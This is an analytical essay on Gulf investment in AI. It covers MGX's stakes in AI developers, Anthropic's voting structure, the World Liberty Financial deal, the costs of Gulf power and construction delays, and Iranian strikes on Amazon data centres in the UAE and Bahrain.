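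### Shares in AI companies

Buying shares has been the most profitable use of Gulf money so far. MGX took part in most of the largest AI financings of 2026, according to Varghese and to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Company | Size of the whole round | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
| February | Anthropic | $30 billion | Co-leader |
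| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-leader |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | Participant |
| November | Anthropic (stock market listing) | $81.3 billion | Added to its stake |

The sums are each company's total from all investors, and MGX contributed much less. Its first fund, which closed in mid-2026, has only $49 billion for all its investments, and by then it had invested in 14 companies. MGX raised much of this money from outsiders, including pension funds (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026). Abu Dhabi had never raised money abroad on this scale. It can now buy larger stakes than its own money would allow, but it has to share the profits.

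MGX told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake had gained about $20 billion by 19 November 2026, shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. That is more than half of the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI expects the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi to cost. The gain is unrealised, so a fall in the share price could erase it before MGX sells.

MGX has made five follow-on investments in OpenAI, and its xAI shares, like Humain's, are now shares in SpaceX. Qatar's sovereign fund, which had invested in Anthropic before, joined the company's $65 billion round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. The Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani paid $50 million in 2024 for Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had owned, and now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

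MGX's role in the American Stargate project is again to provide capital. When the partners announced the project in January 2025, they made SoftBank responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. MGX is therefore helping to pay for data centres whose computing power goes to OpenAI. The arrangement is similar in France, where MGX is planning a campus of up to three gigawatts with the AI developer Mistral and a French state bank, and Mistral gets priority access to the computing power.

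### Why a shareholder has so little control

A share entitles its owner to part of any profits the company pays out, and usually to a vote. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors, who appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive decides who may use the company's models. An investor with 5 percent of the votes can be outvoted by the other shareholders. Large investors sometimes negotiate extra rights, such as a board seat, regular financial information or a veto over the sale of the company. Microsoft got a board seat with its minority stake in G42. But these rights seldom extend to operating decisions, and an ordinary share doesn't entitle its owner to model weights or computing time.

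Founders of technology companies often weaken outside shareholders further by creating several classes of shares. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with US regulators before the listing, sets out who votes on what:

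| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company formed by the co-founders | A single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | A trust with no financial interest in the company | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters only |

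If MGX's stake were worth $60 billion, MGX would own 4 percent of Anthropic, which was valued at about $1.5 trillion at listing (Faisal, 2026, *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*). If all its shares were Class A, it would have around 2 percent of the general vote, or slightly more because Class N shares don't count. The founders could outvote MGX and every other investor combined. The general vote also decides only a minority of board seats, because the trust picks most of the directors.

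The US government is a second obstacle, because its Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review foreign purchases on security grounds. Its long review of G42's stake in the American chipmaker Cerebras reportedly delayed the company's planned stock market listing before CFIUS approved the stake in March 2025. A Gulf fund that asks for a board seat or technical information invites this scrutiny. Passive investments can usually be made faster, so MGX can most easily buy the shares that give it the least influence.

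A shareholder can still have informal influence if a company needs its money. AI developers need a lot of capital, and a chief executive who hopes to raise another few billion dollars from an investor next year has a reason to listen to that investor. This influence is weaker if the company could easily raise the money elsewhere.

### Amodei's memo and what Anthropic did next

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff in a message that Wired published in July 2025 that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that the decision would probably enrich dictators and called that a real drawback. But he estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

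Amodei opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. He thought a purely financial stake in Anthropic would not do that, but he saw a risk that the prospect of money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company.

The company then did what he had proposed. In September 2025 Anthropic announced a $13 billion round that valued it at $183 billion, with Qatar's sovereign fund among the investors (Anthropic, 2025). By February 2026 MGX held a stake and was co-leading the next round. Abu Dhabi and Qatar invested again in May, in a round five times the size of September's.

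That same month Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused the company of a double standard because the paper concentrated on China and did not mention that an authoritarian monarchy owned part of Anthropic. That omission is hard to defend. But Biddle's criticism is stronger as an objection to Anthropic's choice of investors than as evidence of Emirati control, because MGX can have so few votes. Under Amodei's distinction, the company could take Abu Dhabi's money and still oppose giving the emirate large clusters of chips.

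His worry about soft power looked less pressing by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Investors also ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the listing offered. With that much cash and demand, the company could manage without any one shareholder. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it may need large investors again if its revenue disappoints.

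Anthropic's success has therefore made the Gulf funds richer, but the company now needs their money less. They had the most bargaining power when Anthropic was short of money, and even then Amodei intended to offer them only a financial stake.

### The World Liberty Financial stake

Sheikh Tahnoon is also linked to a purchase outside the AI industry that has caused more controversy than any of MGX's. On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration, Aryam Investment 1 agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The deal was secret until The Wall Street Journal reported it a year later. Trump's son Eric signed the agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026).

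The deal was the centre of a June 2026 report by the Senate Banking Democrats, according to *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (IANS, 2026). Trump family companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and Steve Witkoff's family received at least $31 million. Witkoff, who co-founded World Liberty and became Trump's Middle East envoy, had met Sheikh Tahnoon in the UAE about a week before Aryam was registered. After the purchase, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

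In a second transaction, in May 2025, MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital token that World Liberty issues and promises to redeem for one dollar. The issuer of such a token keeps the dollars in reserve and earns interest on them. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. MGX still got its stake in Binance for the $2 billion, so the benefit to the family may have cost MGX little or nothing.

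The Democrats list ten decisions since March 2025 that they say benefited the UAE. Those on chips include the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year and G42's licence for 35,000. Others include CFIUS's approval of the Cerebras investment, a $1.4 billion arms sale, the pardon of Binance's founder and MGX's 15 percent stake in TikTok's American business. The Democrats conclude that these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

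Trump confirmed in November 2026 that he co-owns World Liberty, but said he knew nothing about its Emirati investors. The White House has maintained that his children manage his assets through a trust and that he has no conflict of interest.

Some decisions on the list are more suspicious than others. The end of the Diffusion Rule is weak evidence, because Nvidia and Oracle had lobbied against the rule and dozens of countries benefited. G42's licence is also weak evidence, because Saudi Arabia's Humain received one for the same number of chips on the same day without any known stake in World Liberty, although Saudi companies have other business with the Trump family. The reported fivefold increase in the UAE's chip allocation, which some American officials thought too generous, is harder to dismiss. But the UAE was also promising $1.4 trillion and matching investment for its chips, and those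 promises alone might have persuaded a president eager for foreign investment.

Nobody has publicly shown that Trump or his officials promised chips in return for the $500 million, that Trump knew who the buyer was, or that he would have decided differently without the deal. There was still a conflict of interest, because the president's family was in business with G42's chairman while the government was deciding how many chips G42 could have. Witkoff's family had also profited from the deal.

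Much also depends on whether the price was fair. Aryam paid $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty, and anything it paid above the stake's real value was closer to a gift than an investment. The Democrats say the terms were unusually favourable to the Trump family, but World Liberty was only four months old at the time, so its value would have been hard to judge.

More evidence may come from the courts and Congress. World Liberty filed a disclosure about its owners in August 2026 in a lawsuit brought by the cryptocurrency billionaire Justin Sun, according to *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. The deal was under renewed scrutiny by late November (IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026)). The Senate report came from Democrats, then in the minority, and relied mainly on press accounts. Democrats won both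 houses of Congress in November, and from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents. Any goodwill the stake bought Abu Dhabi was with one president's family, and the stake has given that president's opponents a reason to look more closely at the chips.

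## What Gulf electricity and land are worth

Besides capital, the Gulf states offer AI companies electricity and land. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips, so cheap power saves their owner only a few percent. Getting power quickly is worth more, because the owner earns nothing from the chips until they have power. Before the war with Iran, the UAE could probably get a large data centre running slightly sooner than the United States could, though the best American sites were faster still. The war has probably ended that lead.

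### Why American power and sites ran short

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes how the American grid fell behind. A new power source took an average of five years to connect in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Grid companies built 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year in the five years before. Buyers of large transformers, which change the voltage of the current, now wait more than two years on average and sometimes five.

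Many developers avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. On average, American projects that did so began operating 13 months after they started, compared with 25 months for projects that relied on the grid. But so many companies are now doing this that turbines are scarce too. Large ones take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. On-site power also costs more than grid power in most places and is hard to run at the scale of a gigawatt.

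Local opposition has made sites harder to find in the United States. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures limiting or opposing data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Ohio had 21 of the contests and Illinois seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, which would rule out any serious AI site. Voters worried about water, noise, land and pressure on the grid. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

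These votes apply only in the places that held them, so a developer can still build in the next county or in Texas. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, and Amazon and Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts running in Indiana within 18 months. The shortages have left fewer American sites to choose from and made delays more likely, but they have not stopped companies from building. So a Gulf site is useful to an American company mainly as a hedge against shortages and delays at home.

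### What the Gulf offers instead

Most accounts of the Gulf's strengths in AI begin with cheap energy. The Baker Institute (2026) lists "abundant low-cost electricity" among those strengths. Saudi Arabia's official tariff for cloud computing is $48 per megawatt-hour, according to Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025) in *AI and Energy*, though when they wrote, the government had not yet decided exactly what AI data centres would pay. The UAE's price advantage is less certain. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared 100-megawatt sites in the UAE and the United States and found that energy was cheaper in the United States.

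The land is worth little compared with the data centres built on it. Land for American data centres sold for an average of $244,000 an acre in 2024. At that price, the ten square miles of the Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $1.6 billion, less than 1 percent of the roughly $190 billion needed to build and equip all five gigawatts. American sites with a power connection sell for much more, but mostly because of the connection. So when a Gulf government provides land, the valuable part is its promise to bring electricity there.

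Gulf governments can keep that promise because they control most of what a project needs. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and a town council. Residents of Abu Dhabi cannot force a public vote on a data centre. EnterpriseAM reports that Taqa, Abu Dhabi's state energy company, plans $10.9 billion of upgrades. It also mentions fast-track approvals and a zero rate of value-added tax on most data-centre business.

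But some of the evidence for Gulf speed is irrelevant to AI. EnterpriseAM reported that Dubai's utility connects commercial customers within five days, but only for loads up to 150 kilowatts, roughly enough for a single rack of GB300 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that power cuts become more likely if planners rush to add large data centres before reinforcing the network.

### Heat, water, gas and workers

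Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and removing it takes more electricity when the air outside is hot. Engineers measure this overhead by dividing a site's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computers. Existing Saudi data centres have a ratio of 1.5 to 1.8, Alshehri and colleagues report, while the ratio for AI data centres in cool climates is typically about 1.1. New sites with liquid cooling should have a lower ratio than the Saudi average. Stargate UAE is supposed to need 1.4 gigawatts in total to run one gigawatt of computing equipment.

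Many data centres also evaporate water to carry the heat away. A one-megawatt site can use up to 25.5 million litres a year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would use about 70 million litres a day. The UAE and Saudi Arabia get much of their drinking water by desalinating seawater. Builders can choose cooling systems that use almost no water, but these generally need more electricity.

Fuel is a limit in both countries, despite their oil and gas. The UAE has long imported some of its gas from Qatar by pipeline, and Saudi Arabia still burns oil in some power stations. That oil has a market value even if the kingdom charges itself nothing for it. A power station generates roughly 0.6 megawatt-hours from a barrel. Nearly three months into the war, oil cost about $100 a barrel, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*, so the fuel for one megawatt-hour was worth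 around $165, more than three times the cloud tariff. The kingdom gave up less than this if it could not have exported the oil because the Strait of Hormuz was closed. Even so, the tariff is low partly because the state subsidises it. Solar and nuclear power reduce the need for oil and gas, but solar needs batteries or gas at night, and nuclear plants take many years to build.

The electricity use is also large for countries of this size. EnterpriseAM reports a forecast that annual use will rise to 12.6 terawatt-hours (12.6 million megawatt-hours), or just over 6 percent of the UAE's electricity. One gigawatt of computing would need about that much. At that rate, the full five-gigawatt campus would use almost a third as much electricity as the country does now.

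Saudi data centres used 2.8 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, less than 1 percent of the national total. Alshehri and colleagues expect them to use between 10 and 42 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 3 to 12 percent of the total. The 16 gigawatts that the energy ministry has promised Humain would use 140 terawatt-hours a year at full load, nearly 40 percent of the electricity that study projects for the entire kingdom, so the ministry can only fulfil its promise over the long term. New gas plants in the Gulf also need turbines and transformers from the same manufacturers that supply American developers, such as GE Vernova, and Gulf governments can't shorten the wait by decree.

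The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. In May 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast more than six gigawatts of working data centres in the Middle East by 2030. AI data centres worldwide will probably use over 100 gigawatts by then, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The Gulf could therefore relieve the shortage for a few companies, but not for the whole industry.

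Both countries import much of their labour. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale in the AI value* points out that low wages for construction workers are an advantage. Specialists are harder to replace. Only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers were educated in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States, according to a workforce report cited by Just Security. People who came for a job can leave during missile attacks or ask for more money to stay.

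### One gigawatt for a year

A rough calculation shows that the price of electricity matters little to whoever owns the chips. It assumes one gigawatt of computing equipment running at full power all year (8,760 hours). Electricity at the Gulf site is priced at the Saudi cloud tariff, and the site has the average Saudi overhead. Electricity at the American site costs $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly the average for American industry, and the site has the lower overhead of a modern building.

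| | Gulf site | US site |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the computers | 8.76 terawatt-hours | 8.76 terawatt-hours |
| Ratio of total use to computer use | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Total electricity | 13.1 terawatt-hours | 10.5 terawatt-hours |
| Price per megawatt-hour | $48 | $80 |
| Annual electricity bill | $631 million | $841 million |
| Computing equipment, per year | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Electricity and equipment together | $8.2 billion | $8.4 billion |

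The equipment cost is based on Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Bank of America's analysts put computing equipment at about 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, which gives $30.3 billion, and the table spreads this over four years. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes that the chips last only three years, which would raise the yearly cost to $10.1 billion and make electricity an even smaller share of the total.

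The Gulf tariff is 40 percent lower than the American price, but the total cost is only 2.5 percent lower. The extra cooling needed in the Gulf's heat cancels more than a third of the saving on electricity. An American site that paid $60 per megawatt-hour would have the same bill as the Gulf site, and developers look for sites at that price. If Gulf electricity were free, the owner would save $841 million a year compared with the American site, or 10 percent of the total cost.

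Cheap power therefore doesn't easily explain Tareq Amin's sales pitch for Humain, that computing costs about 30 percent less in its data centres. He may be comparing data-centre rents that exclude the cost of chips, or Humain may be accepting lower profits to win customers.

Electricity prices matter much more when the cost of chips is excluded. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* attributes regional differences in cost to electricity prices and cooling needs. This appears to differ from the table only because the paper models colocation, in which a landlord rents out space and power but not chips. By Amin's figures, a gigawatt of data centres without chips costs $11 billion to $12 billion. Spread over 15 years, that is less than $800 million a year, not much more than the electricity bill. Cheap power is therefore a real advantage in renting out data centres, but a much smaller one in providing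 computing.

Alshehri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Saudi Arabia, even though they assume a capital cost only about a quarter of Epoch AI's. In their model, doubling the electricity tariff raises the cost of computing by roughly 10 percent. Leaving machines idle raises it far more, with each unit of computing costing nearly seven times as much at 10 percent of full load as at 80 percent. They advise the kingdom to focus on efficiency and steady use because even cheaper electricity would help little.

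### What a few months are worth

The Carnegie study shares two of its three authors with the Just Security article on the Gulf. It models the finances of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, including the United States and the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. For each country, it combines revenue, costs and taxes over twelve years with an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. It discounts future money by 6 percent a year, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. In this model, the American site is worth roughly $10 billion.

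| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

A year's delay costs more than doubling the electricity price would. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the analysis is similar for a one-gigawatt site, so the losses from delay should grow about tenfold, to nearly $600 million a month. In the example above, cheaper Gulf electricity saves about $840 million over the chips' four-year life, which a six-week delay would cancel.

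Most of the cost of delay comes from the discount rate. At 6 percent, $10 billion received a year late is worth $566 million less, close to the model's figure. A hyperscaler with plenty of cash can use a rate that low. At the 10 percent that Alshehri and colleagues assume, a year's delay would cost about 9 percent of the value, so companies with a higher cost of capital have more reason to hurry. The model may understate the cost to an AI developer, which could lose customers to a rival while it waits.

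Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, before the war, a UAE project took about 22 months from approval to running its first chips, and an American one 24. They assume it takes another year to reach the full 100 megawatts. Each figure is an average for sites with their own power and sites that wait for the grid, which in the United States take 18 and 30 months respectively.

The Emirati figure is much less reliable than the American one because it depends largely on Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE, which had no running chips when the study appeared. A similar data centre in Ajman was over a year late. The study reports only moderate to low confidence in its estimates for countries other than the United States. The Emirati estimate has held up fairly well so far. Counting from the announcement in May 2025, Stargate UAE has until March 2027 to match the average, and its first two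 buildings were complete by early December 2026. Still, a difference of two months is well within the uncertainty.

In the peacetime version of the model, a data centre in the UAE is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, or about $350 million. The paper attributes this largely to speed, but by its own figures saving two months is worth only about $120 million. Lower taxes presumably explain much of the rest, since neither the paper nor GovAI found that the UAE had a substantial cost advantage. The model also discounts by whole years, so its results jump when a delay pushes the purchase of chips into the next year.

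Revenue affects a site's value more than any of these factors. The calculation uses the same revenue for every location: $10 per chip-hour at first, with the chips in use 70 percent of the time. A 5 percent rise in revenue raises the site's value by 8.5 percent. At that ratio, a Gulf site that earned only 2 percent less than an American one would lose its whole advantage. A few idle racks, or a small discount to attract cautious customers, would reduce revenue by that much.

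### The model in wartime

The study adds two wartime cases for the UAE. Just Security repeats the milder one and calls its assumptions relatively conservative.

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | Six months | One year |
| Increase in construction costs other than computing equipment | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| War insurance, per year | 0.5 percent of capital cost | 1 percent of capital cost |
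| Value compared with a US site | 1.7 percent lower | 7.8 percent lower |

In the short war, the UAE loses about five percentage points relative to the United States. Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, which puts a 100-megawatt site at about $3.8 billion, allows a rough breakdown of that loss. The six-month delay reduces the site's value by some $350 million, higher construction costs by about $75 million, and insurance, at $19 million a year, by perhaps $160 million over twelve years. Delay therefore accounts for around 60 percent of the loss.

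Insurance is the assumption most likely to be wrong. By one estimate in the study, the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million per $100 million insured, and insurers lowered the maximum they would cover. If that is an annual price, it is ten times the rate in the short-war case. At that rate, full cover for the 100-megawatt site would cost $190 million a year, which no tax break or cheap electricity could offset. An owner might prefer to insure only part of the site or let the state carry the risk.

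It is hard to tell which case is closer to reality. The ceasefire collapsed in July 2026, a month after the study came out, so the short-war case already looks optimistic. But the first two Stargate UAE buildings seem to have been only two or three months late. Builders had started those well before the war, so disrupted ports and a lack of engineers may delay later buildings more.

Lower returns also matter less to the Gulf states than to the companies they want to attract. A hyperscaler can build in Texas or Finland if the UAE becomes too expensive, but G42 and Humain are supposed to put computing power in their own countries. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* found that state-backed firms were still building. The Gulf governments will therefore probably pay for more of each project, or take on its risks, to keep American tenants interested.

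### Training models or answering users

Developers can train a model anywhere, because no user is waiting for an immediate reply. Training needs many chips with a steady supply of power. A gigawatt campus on one site can provide this, which makes Abu Dhabi attractive in that respect. But a frontier training run there would put a developer's most valuable work within range of Iranian missiles, and Amodei and others object to large training clusters in the Gulf on political grounds.

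A finished model can run at several sites at once, so if one site fails, the company can send users to another, provided it has spare chips. This makes running models better suited to a dangerous region. It also fits the Gulf's main geographical selling point, its closeness to users in Asia and Africa.

Being close to users brings little benefit for most of today's uses of AI. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 20 milliseconds to cover the roughly 4,000 kilometres from Mumbai to Abu Dhabi and back. The round trip to Texas takes about 140 milliseconds. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice the difference, but it could matter for live translation, industrial robots or vehicles that depend on a distant model. Privacy laws are often a better reason to compute nearby, but a server in Abu Dhabi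 is no more useful than one in Texas if another country requires its data to stay within its borders.

Fewer people also live near the UAE than the US Department of Commerce claimed when it put nearly half of humanity within 3,200 kilometres. In LSE's *The world's tightest cluster of people* (2015), the economist Danny Quah found that the smallest circle containing more than half of humanity has a radius of about 3,300 kilometres and is centred in Myanmar. That circle includes India and nearly all of China. A circle with a 3,200-kilometre radius around Abu Dhabi includes most of India but almost none of China's 1.4 billion people.

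The countries and parts of countries inside the Abu Dhabi circle have a total of about 2.4 billion people, or 30 percent of the world's population. The circle covers the Middle East, Pakistan, Egypt, Ethiopia and most of Central Asia. Nairobi and Dhaka are just outside it, and Lagos and Jakarta are far beyond. The radius would have to be about 5,000 kilometres to include nearly half the world's population. The Emirati version of the announcement, UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1 of new 5GW AI* (2025), repeats "nearly half" but leaves out the distance, which makes the claim easier to defend.

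About half of those 2.4 billion people live in India, so the case for serving foreign users from the Gulf depends heavily on one country. Building in India is slow, at an estimated 39 months for a data centre that waits for a grid connection, which gives Abu Dhabi an opening for a few years. But the Indian government wants the data centres in India and has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators. In the Carnegie model, India would overtake the United States if it could build as fast as the UAE.

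The safest customers for Gulf computing are therefore Gulf ministries, banks, and oil companies such as Aramco, which have reasons to keep their data in the country. Many recent deals are for practical uses by such customers. According to Just Security, Aramco is working with IBM on industrial uses of AI, and Saudi officials were already talking more about applications than about training new models before the war began. These customers will pay for nearby computing even if it costs a little more, but they need much less than the gigawatts the two countries have planned.

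## Iranian attacks and the safety of Gulf sites

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later, Amazon stopped trying to recover some of its customers' data. The UAE is now reportedly redesigning its five-gigawatt campus to withstand attack. Sites in the Gulf states carry defence costs that a site in Texas does not.

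### The attacks

President Trump announced "major combat operations" against Iran on 28 February. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reported on 2 March that Amazon had said only that "objects" struck its UAE data centre and caused a fire. Amazon later confirmed that the objects were drones.

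| Date in 2026 | Target | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites in the UAE | Drones hit both directly |
| 1 March | Amazon site in Bahrain | A drone strike close by damaged it |
| April | Amazon in Bahrain | Further damage took the whole Bahrain service offline |
| April | Stargate UAE | Iran's armed forces threatened it in a video |
| July | Amazon in Bahrain | Missiles hit it again; Iran claims to have destroyed it |

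In Dubai, shrapnel from an interception also caused limited damage to an Oracle building, according to Atalan, in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but it did not hold. On 9 July Iran fired missiles at Gulf states after new American airstrikes (Scripps News' *Iran launches missiles at Gulf states after new US strikes* (2026)). On 21 July Iranian state-linked media said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). Just Security also reported that missiles had hit Amazon's data centres there, but only Iran has said they were destroyed. The July attack can't have interrupted much, because the Bahrain service had been offline since April.

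Another truce followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) noted that two diplomatic efforts since February had each produced a pause in the fighting but no lasting agreement. In early December the talks were stalled, the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. On 6 December an unknown projectile struck a tanker at anchor off Khor Fakkan, on the UAE's east coast.

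The table may omit some damage, because official accounts of the war have been unreliable. The investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes, according to the German broadcaster DW. In late June an American official said Iranian attacks on Kuwait and Bahrain had failed, but on the same day rescuers were working in a Bahraini apartment building that the country's interior ministry said a drone had hit (Shalvey (2026), in *Iran live updates*).

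### What Amazon's customers lost

The March strikes interrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The US military also uses Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work.

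Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power supplies. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can keep running if one fails. This protects well against a fire or a power cut, but less well against an enemy who can attack several zones at once. Atalan notes that Amazon designed the buildings' physical security mainly to keep out intruders, not to withstand drones. The drones damaged structures and cut the power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage.

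On 15 September Amazon announced that some of the losses were permanent. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, gives the details:

| | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| Data lost for good | Anything stored only in one of the three zones | Anything stored only in the Bahrain region |
| Repairs | Continuing in the other two zones | No date given |
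| Next announcement | "In the coming months" | Early 2027 |

Amazon said most customers had already restored backups or copied data they could still reach, and were running again in other regions (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The companies that suffered most were presumably those that kept everything in one place, to save money or to obey laws requiring data to stay in the country.

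Some customers looked outside the Gulf. Atalan reports that Indian data-centre companies received enquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks. Many of these enquiries probably came to nothing, but they are relevant to the Gulf's safest source of demand, the ministries and banks that want their data close to home. Atalan expects these customers to push for backups abroad. Their governments will then have to weigh the risk of foreign courts gaining access to data stored abroad against the risk of Iranian drones hitting data centres at home.

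Atalan also suggests that Gulf states should back up each other's data centres, so that Saudi or Qatari sites could take over if the UAE's failed. This would help after an isolated attack, but it would have been less reliable in March, when Iran hit sites in two Gulf countries on the same morning.

Even an undamaged data centre needs cables to reach its users. Most of the Gulf's cables run through the Strait of Hormuz or the Red Sea, and by March both were conflict zones. An internet analyst quoted in Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which both routes had closed at once. The threat to cables extends to Saudi Arabia, where Humain's planned campus at Neom is much farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi is but lies on the Red Sea. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, had renewed their threats there.

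### A campus in several places

Iran's April video included a map purportedly showing the location of Stargate UAE, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. The partners had not made the location public, though a building site of that size is hard to hide from satellites.

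Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times described the new design, citing six anonymous sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE instead of one ten-square-mile campus. Some sites may be underground. Officials were also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE is mostly flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah, in the north and northeast, which are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

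The new plans also include interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their guidance. Builders would probably use blast-resistant concrete and install extra backup power and cooling. Work on the first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, was to continue on the original site with some added protection.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" to meet standards of security and resilience. These statements are consistent if G42 meant the first phase, which the sources also expected to go ahead. But G42 did not deny that the other four gigawatts might move. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how much time and money the changes would add.

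How much protection the UAE needs depends on how many weapons get through. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, gives figures up to 6 May:

| | Launched by Iran | Reached the ground and hit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 2,201 | 150 | 6.8 percent |
| Drones | 5,208 | 253 | 4.9 percent |

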